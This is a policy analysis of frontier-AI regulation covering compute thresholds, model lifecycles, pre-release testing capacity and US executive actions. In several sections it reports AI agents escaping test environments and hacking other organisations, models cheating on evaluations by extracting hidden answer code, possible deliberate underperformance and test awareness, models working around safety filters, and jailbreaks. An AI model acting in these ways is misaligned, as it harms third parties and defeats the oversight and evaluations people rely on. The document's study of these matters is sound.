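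A model with 400 billion parameters (N = 4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion tokens of training data (D = 1.5 × 10^13) would require about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is nearly the same size, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This puts the model in the Act's class of models with systemic risk, and its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act start at 10^26 FLOP, the figure used in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. That is ten times higher, so a model can be above the EU's threshold and below California's. When *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) came out,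 no developer had officially reported a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold was a guess about future models.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers have to set aside chips for a large training run, so they can estimate the total before it starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP, even if training is still under way. The provider must give the figure to two significant digits and describe how it was calculated. A regulator can check the figure against records of chips and running time, whereas a rule for "very capable" models would lead to disputes about which tests to use.

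A model's compute figure is hard to dispute only for someone who can see the developer's records. Outsiders often have to estimate it. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, but it had enough information for a high-precision estimate of only nine. For many of the others, it inferred the compute from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known figures.

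The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, and exceeding the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A provider can argue otherwise, but it must supply the evidence. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the model still has the underlying ability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable or influential as those above it.

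### How models outgrow a threshold

If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A developer could then match a model at California's threshold of 10^26 with one far below it. The new model would still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but about a month later a developer could reach the same ability below that threshold too.

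Researchers disagree widely about how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses a figure of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. It derives this from the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached about threefold in the same way. Running costs are only indirect evidence about training, but an older study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain a year.

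Estimates that focus on recent models are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, estimated gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averaged the results. It included gains from refining models after pre-training and tracked the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Its forecast for the next year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold and an 80% range of 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Many developers do not publish their training compute, and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long.

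Progress may have sped up since those estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, November 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models. The figures measure each model's error in predicting text it has not seen, taken from OpenAI's own codebase. Since early 2026 this error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. That speedup cannot be converted directly into a rate at which thresholds go out of date, because OpenAI may also have trained the newer models with more compute. Even so, the threefold estimate looks conservative for 2026.

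| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | 10^26 FLOP ability after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, forecast | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, highest estimate | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute to reach a certain ability. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within twelve months. If it fell 60-fold a year, after two years it would be below 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose.

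Small developers may not benefit as much as these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs grow. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a developer with few chips would gain less efficiency than frontier developers from the same methods. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23, a 100,000-fold increase.

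Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models use more of this computing, and Bengio and colleagues credit it with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Using more of it does not change the weights or the training total, so a model can become more capable in practice without moving closer to a legal threshold.

A newer model can use less total training compute than the one it replaces. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on refining a smaller base model for GPT-5. Refinement counts as training, but GPT-5's total was probably still smaller. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably not continue this decrease.

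Distillation from a stronger model lowers the compute count further. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and needed about 3% of the compute. If the same ratio applied to a 10^26 FLOP model, the copy would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both thresholds. Today's models do far more than DistilBERT could, and a copy made with so little compute would probably lose more of their abilities. The AI Act's recitals count compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would include producing the stronger model's answers, but that is usually a small fraction of the compute used to make the stronger model.

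### Whether to raise the line or lower it

The number of models above each threshold is growing quickly. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. It estimated that only two were above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for which the figure was speculative.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of ten, the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models (plausibly 10 to 80) above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. It counted a base model and everything refined from it as one model,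 so a law that counted each version separately would cover many more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold, partly to spare their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio also favoured revising it. *The Closing Window* (2026), by contrast, argues that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less and less compute, a threshold meant to catch those models has to come down. It warns that a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough, and regulators could then no longer find dangerous training runs by looking for large clusters of chips.

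These proposals conflict because they use the threshold for different purposes. A regulator that wants to watch the most advanced models has to raise the threshold as models improve, or it will spend its time on models that many rivals have overtaken. One that is trying to catch every model that could help someone build a biological weapon has to lower it as the cost of training such a model falls, because a model remains just as dangerous when a better one comes out.

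The AI Act mostly follows the first approach, defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to rise over time, so a model could lose its systemic-risk classification while remaining just as useful to a criminal. The Commission could still designate the model individually, but would first have to notice it.

### What counts as a new model

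A threshold determines which models a law covers. The law must also specify when the duties begin and whether changing the model starts them again.

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its "lifecycle", from the start of its large pre-training run until people stop using it, however the provider changes it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the provider's later development as "never a new model". By this logic, DeepSeek's R1 would be the same model as V3, from which DeepSeek made it, despite the jump in ability. Companies therefore do not have to file new paperwork for every update, and their duties continue between launches. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks continuously, with fuller checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. When those fuller checks happen depends partly on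 which decisions a provider considers key.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider, with duties limited to the modification, only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example, that is 1.2 × 10^25, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the company cannot find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it can use a third of 10^25 instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents modifications that exceed one-third as exceptional.

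The one-third threshold protects thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary work, but it is a poor guide to danger because removing safeguards or teaching a model one hazardous skill can take very little computing. Officially, the figure is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission could probably pursue a company over a smaller but dangerous change, though the company could reasonably object that it had relied on the published number.

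California's SB 53 applies some duties whenever a developer deploys "a new frontier model" or "a substantially modified version" of one. The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's compute total. An upgrade as large as R1 would presumably qualify as a substantial modification, but the statute does not define the term, so developers make the first judgement themselves, perhaps every few weeks.

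Both laws also depend heavily on a model's release. California's law defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The largest developers have a separate duty to report on risks from internal use. The EU's law usually applies once a company places a model on the market, which means first supplying it there commercially. A company can run its strongest model internally for months before releasing it.

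### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first enforcement inquiries concern this gap. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Without naming the companies, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the AI Office's first requests cover security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

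*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the incidents fall outside the AI Act altogether. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents were in tests when they escaped. On a plain reading, a developer that had not yet released the model had no obligations under the Act, whatever happened in the test.

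The EU AI Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is plainly no longer confined to a laboratory. But *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. Lawmakers seem to have had planned trials in mind, so it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing.

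The Commission could argue more convincingly that some duties begin before release. Its guidelines treat pre-training as the start of a model's lifecycle and require notice of a very large model before training ends. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

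The guidelines' broad idea of a model might also help the Commission. If a company is testing a new version built on a base model it already sells, then by the Commission's logic the model is already on the market, and the exemption for pre-market testing should not apply. This argument would not work for an entirely new model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more broadly that internal deployment can itself trigger the Act, for instance when a developer gives its own staff an AI system to use in their work. Under that reading, early experiments would stay exempt but routine internal use would be covered.

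None of these readings is settled, because the guidelines do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings, possibly in December or January, but it had not done so as of 6 December. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. If the Commission goes ahead and loses on the exemption, EU law will do little to control a dangerous model while only its developer is using it. A win would extend supervision to company research, which the drafters of the exemption wanted to leave free.

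### Models that keep learning after release

The existing legal categories assume that a developer finishes a model before supplying it. Continual learning would undo that assumption, because a model with this ability would update its own weights from what it encountered in use. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, wrote that no lab had yet released a general-purpose model that could do this as a human brain does. Some companies had taken partial steps. The coding company Cursor was updating one of its models several times a day, and several labs had added memory features that carry information about a user from one session to the next.

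If a model could keep learning after launch, the compute total taken at launch would be a worse guide to its abilities, and evaluations done before launch would go out of date. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that works in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory and slowly picks up knowledge useful for making weapons, without anyone intending it. If every customer's copy learned separately, there would eventually be at least as many models as users.

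If models kept learning after release, the EU's rules would depend on where the learning took place. If it happened on the provider's servers, the Commission could treat it as another stage in the same model's lifecycle, and the provider would have to monitor thousands of diverging copies. If customers ran the model on their own computers, each of them would be modifying it. Hardly any would reach the threshold of a third of the original training compute, so usually nobody would take on new duties, however much the copy changed. Under California's wording, a model that changes a little every day may never have a moment at which it becomes "substantially modified", and no new deployment would prompt the developer to check.

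Responsibility would also become harder to assign. Suppose a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually makes it discriminate. Wilf-Townsend points out that the agent caused the change but is probably the person least able to detect it. Regulators might respond by continuously monitoring individual copies, but that would reveal a lot about their users. They could also limit how much developers let their models change, which might be simpler while most customers still use models through the developers' servers.

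### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

Regulators could test what a model can do, which is what they want to know. A capability test could catch a small distilled model, and its results would reflect gains from better methods and from computing at the time of use. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer would learn whether its model was covered only during or after training. Developers can also train their models to do well on known tests. The Commission decided that it could not list in advance every ability that makes a model general-purpose, although it may use benchmarks in future.

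*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination. This seems the most sensible way to use it. The threshold can be low if crossing it requires only a notice and some tests, and the expensive duties apply only to models whose results are worrying. A low threshold would still miss some distilled models and would give the regulator more notices to read.

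Rules could instead apply to companies. A law could cover any developer whose AI spending or revenue exceeds a certain amount, and officials could then examine its security, testing and internal use of models as a whole. They would not need to decide whether each update was a new model, and a research exemption tied to release would matter less. California already combines the two methods, since the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Company-based rules could miss a small company that produces a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as the necessary compute falls. Wilf-Townsend adds that supervising a developer's conduct would achieve less if important changes happened after release, in customers' hands.

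Lawmakers can also let officials change the thresholds. The Commission may adjust those in the AI Act, or add benchmarks to them, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It has been slow to use this power. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but it put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. California's technology department must recommend changes to the state's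 definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

Regulators have some reason to hesitate to change a threshold, because companies plan training runs around the published number and would find it hard to follow one that moved every few months. A formula could make the changes predictable. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date and forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. An office with a few dozen specialists could manage that workload. But the formula would also release older models from supervision even if they were still dangerous, and a developer could not be sure in advance whether its own model would count, since that would depend on the training runs of rivals, who often keep their figures secret.

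## How much testing fits before a release

Outside testers usually have a few days to three weeks with a new frontier model before its launch. In that time they can run their existing tests and compare the model with earlier ones, but they can rarely build new tests or follow up a strange result. An office that spent 30 days reviewing each flagship release would have about three models under review at any time, or seven or eight if launches came every four days.

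### From first access to launch

METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, has published an unusually detailed account of one pre-release test. Over two weeks in November 2025 it examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming.

A test starts with an agreement on access. Testers need more than customers get, ideally including a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. They also want to see the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem, since this can reveal cheating. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and received an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, on 4 November and access to the model's reasoning a day later. METR also sent OpenAI questions that testing alone could not answer, such as whether training had given the model an incentive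 to hide its reasoning. OpenAI took five days to answer the most important ones. METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them.

Testers also have to choose which dangers to look for, and the choice determines which specialists they need. METR considered two dangers: that AI could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and that it could acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of humans. METR did not assess whether AI could help with weapons or persuade people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's launch report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes panels of experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence.

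METR then ran the model on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and compared its success rate with the time each task takes a skilled person. It used the results to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to almost 6 hours.

Computers can run many such tasks at once, but tests with people take longer to arrange. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts then graded the plans and could not reliably tell the plant specialists' work from the general microbiologists' work. This suggested that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise in plants.

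Testers also have to draw out a model's full ability, because a low score may only mean that they set it up badly. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt, the most it had allowed so far, although the model gained little beyond five million. METR also tried two other scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model seemed to do worse with both than with METR's own, but for technical reasons METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks.

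Judging the results takes people who know the tests well. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them by hand. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon by about an hour. Staff also found seven faulty tasks, and leaving these out raised the estimate to almost three and a half hours. Neither correction changed METR's view that the model posed little risk of the two kinds METR had considered.

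Expert judgement can vary much more. Two chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but had less time than that to collect most of its published results. OpenAI supplied a second checkpoint on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that it was the final one. On 12 November, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR collected nearly all its published results after that warning, and it sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

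OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, which came out on 19 November. Their review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR cautions against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

The developer still has to fix whatever the testers find, and ideally have the fixed version tested again. It can retrain the model, add filters or restrict access. Anthropic used filters and restricted access in September 2026, when it released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, has filters that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

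Safeguards also take longer to test as they improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, though it still found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

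### How long outside testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects testing times from public documents. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen checked only parts of it, so individual entries may contain errors. METR had 10 business days with each of two later models, Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

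| Model and launch date | Tester | Time with the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week | miclchen |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | a week at most | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | METR |
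| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |

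Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. Every testing period in the table is shorter. These periods may not be typical, because many developers do not disclose how long testers had. They also show no clear trend. METR had longer with Anthropic's models in 2026 than in early 2025, while AISI's time fell from eight days to three working days between two versions of Opus. OpenAI's and METR's figures for o3 and o4-mini would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

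Short access limits what testers can conclude. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and decided not to give a formal assessment, because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff, and used its own tests as a supplement. This may be a sensible use of ten days, but it makes the outside assessment depend on the company that wants to sell the model.

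Staff are scarce as well. The EU's AI Office has a few dozen AI safety specialists, who also have duties besides testing. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports from 2025, or about one every 40 days. Britain's AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or about one every 24 days, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By Segreto's count, a new flagship model came out every two weeks in 2025.

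A single incident can also reduce testing capacity. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken action against real people during a cybersecurity test, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI could resume most testing only around 1 October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, during the pause.

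### How many models would be under review at once

The size of the workload follows from a standard formula for queues, known as Little's law:

L = λW

where L is the average number of models under review, λ is the number that arrive each day and W is the number of days each review takes. If a model arrives every 11 days, λ is 1/11. A 30-day review, the length of the window in US policy, then gives L = 30/11, or about 2.7 models.

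| Length of review | One release every 11 days | One release every 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (10 business days) | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 30 days | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 90 days | 8.2 | 22.5 |

The 11-day interval is close to the recent pace of flagship releases, and the four-day interval is roughly the pace of all launches in July 2026. The table assumes the office reviews every release and has enough staff to start each review immediately.

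If a review office has too few staff, a backlog builds up. Suppose an office has two teams, each reviewing one model at a time and taking 30 days per model. Together they finish a review every 15 days, while a new model arrives every 11. Over a year, about 33 models arrive and the teams finish 24, leaving about nine unfinished. The review of a model that arrived at the end of the year would begin roughly four months later, and its developer would probably have a successor ready by then.

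Three teams would together finish a review every ten days, just enough to keep up on average. But developers do not space launches evenly, so a month with eight launches would still create a backlog. The office would need either extra staff who were idle in quiet months or permission to let some models through with less testing.

Sorting models by risk reduces the load considerably. If a quarter of releases get a 90-day review and the rest get a five-day check, the average review takes

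0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 5 = 26.25 days

With a release every four days, about 6.6 models would then be under review at once, compared with 22.5 if every model got the full 90 days. With a release every 11 days, there would be about 2.4 under review, compared with 8.2.

Anthropic already sorts its models in a similar way. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip the most laborious studies, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It reasons that these studies would be unlikely to change its assessment.

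Before they have the full results, officials have to decide which models need a full review. A short check would have to catch models like DeepSeek's R1, which might have looked like a minor revision of V3. Officials might also want to give an open-weight model a full review even if it sets no records, because nobody can recall it later.

### What the results cannot show

A model that fails a dangerous task in a test might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. Testers therefore try to establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and this has become harder. METR (2026) ran a quick test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit without harder tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate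 research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement also drew on past trends and information from Anthropic.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic has stopped using many of its automated tests of these abilities because recent models have beaten the best human scores.

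Some tests also measure the wrong thing. In one that Anthropic uses, a model has to design pieces of DNA that could get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. The automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept others that would never produce a working virus. Anthropic intends to drop the test.

Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in the summer of 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust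 and relied instead on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

A test result applies to the version tested, and a later update can invalidate it. METR (2026) completed its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them almost seven weeks later, on 9 November. By then METR had released a separate assessment based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment.

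Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected, for example if a model deliberately underperformed. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise METR's test tasks fairly easily. It looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 records of the model's work and found none, but this is weak evidence, because the monitor it used for much of the search had caught only 79% of artificial examples. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, based on pre-release tests.

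### Ways to save time

Developers can start testing during training. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of each model and bases its decision on the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. This gives slow studies more time and could reveal a problem while the company can still change the training. But the final model may differ from the one tested. Participants in the biology exercises for Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic describes as representative. Earlier access would probably help outside testers more than a few extra days at the end, provided they could repeat the most important tests on the final version.

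Results from one model can also support conclusions about a similar one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model's biological abilities with those of Mythos 5.1 and carries over the overall rating of misalignment risk from an August report. Reusing earlier results saves a lot of work when models differ only modestly, but it can miss important differences. Without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to act as an agent less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. A reviewer who reused the refusal results for Opus 5 would have missed the change.

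Automated tests are the easiest to repeat after an update, and they suit software tasks with clear answers. They save less time when someone has to check the scores. In the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, almost half of the runs that METR's monitor flagged for cheating turned out not to involve any. Automated tests are also a poor way to judge whether a scientific plan is original and practical, which is why Anthropic still uses expert panels for biology.

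Monitoring after release can find rare behaviour that a short test would probably miss. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 before launch and found that the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Even at 0.01%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would have less than a 10% chance of containing such a case. But when a problem is found only after release, some users encounter it before anyone fixes it. Monitoring also works poorly for open-weight models, which people can run where the developer cannot see them.

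A staged release limits that exposure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first offered the model to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned a general release within weeks. For closed models, a short test followed by a limited release and close monitoring seems a better use of scarce testers than a long review of every version. This approach would not be enough for a model that could cause a catastrophe even if only a few people had access to it.

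Testers could also examine the developer as a whole at regular intervals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR had far more access to internal information than a pre-release test provides. An assessment like this can cover several models at once and does not have to fit between the last checkpoint and the launch. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public could see only part of the basis for METR's conclusions.

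## How the US government has acted without new statutes

In 2026 the US government began to influence when companies released their most capable models, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose. The Trump administration relied on an executive order, a 2018 export control law, private requests and a voluntary accord, and it took most of these steps within days or weeks. But it has not published its rules for reviewing models, and the companies' promises are not legally binding.

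### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration spent its first year undoing President Biden's AI safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It changed course after the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. By early May, the administration was negotiating with the leading labs over its new review effort. Sources at the companies told Axios that they wanted to get defensive tools to cybersecurity teams sooner and hoped to avoid harsher measures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, announced that a task force from several agencies would evaluate leading models before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

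The White House meanwhile prepared an executive order. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early draft would have made review mandatory. By May the draft made review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies in their race with China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also lobbied against the order, according to Fortune (2026).

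Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, noted that the new version cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, although some industry officials had wanted 14, and required agencies to consult the commerce secretary as well.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies could coordinate the repair of software flaws. It also gave them 60 days to create a review process for new models, but it requires nothing of AI companies.

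The review process has two parts. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then ask whether their model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

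The order's 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though news reports often described it as a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage may last, so a developer that takes part could wait considerably longer than 30 days to release the model to the public.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that refused to take part would break no rule in the order. It gives nobody a right to sue the government, which means a developer could not use the order to challenge the NSA's classification in court.

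The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. It would not identify a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it does not address near-term harms such as discrimination or sexual deepfakes. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as squarely about cybersecurity and national security, even as the leading labs warned of wider dangers.

### The export controls on Anthropic

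Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. That Friday, a letter from the Commerce Department required the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

The letter invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains, the act lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) place interim controls on emerging technologies. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the controls also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The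 law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the letter the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

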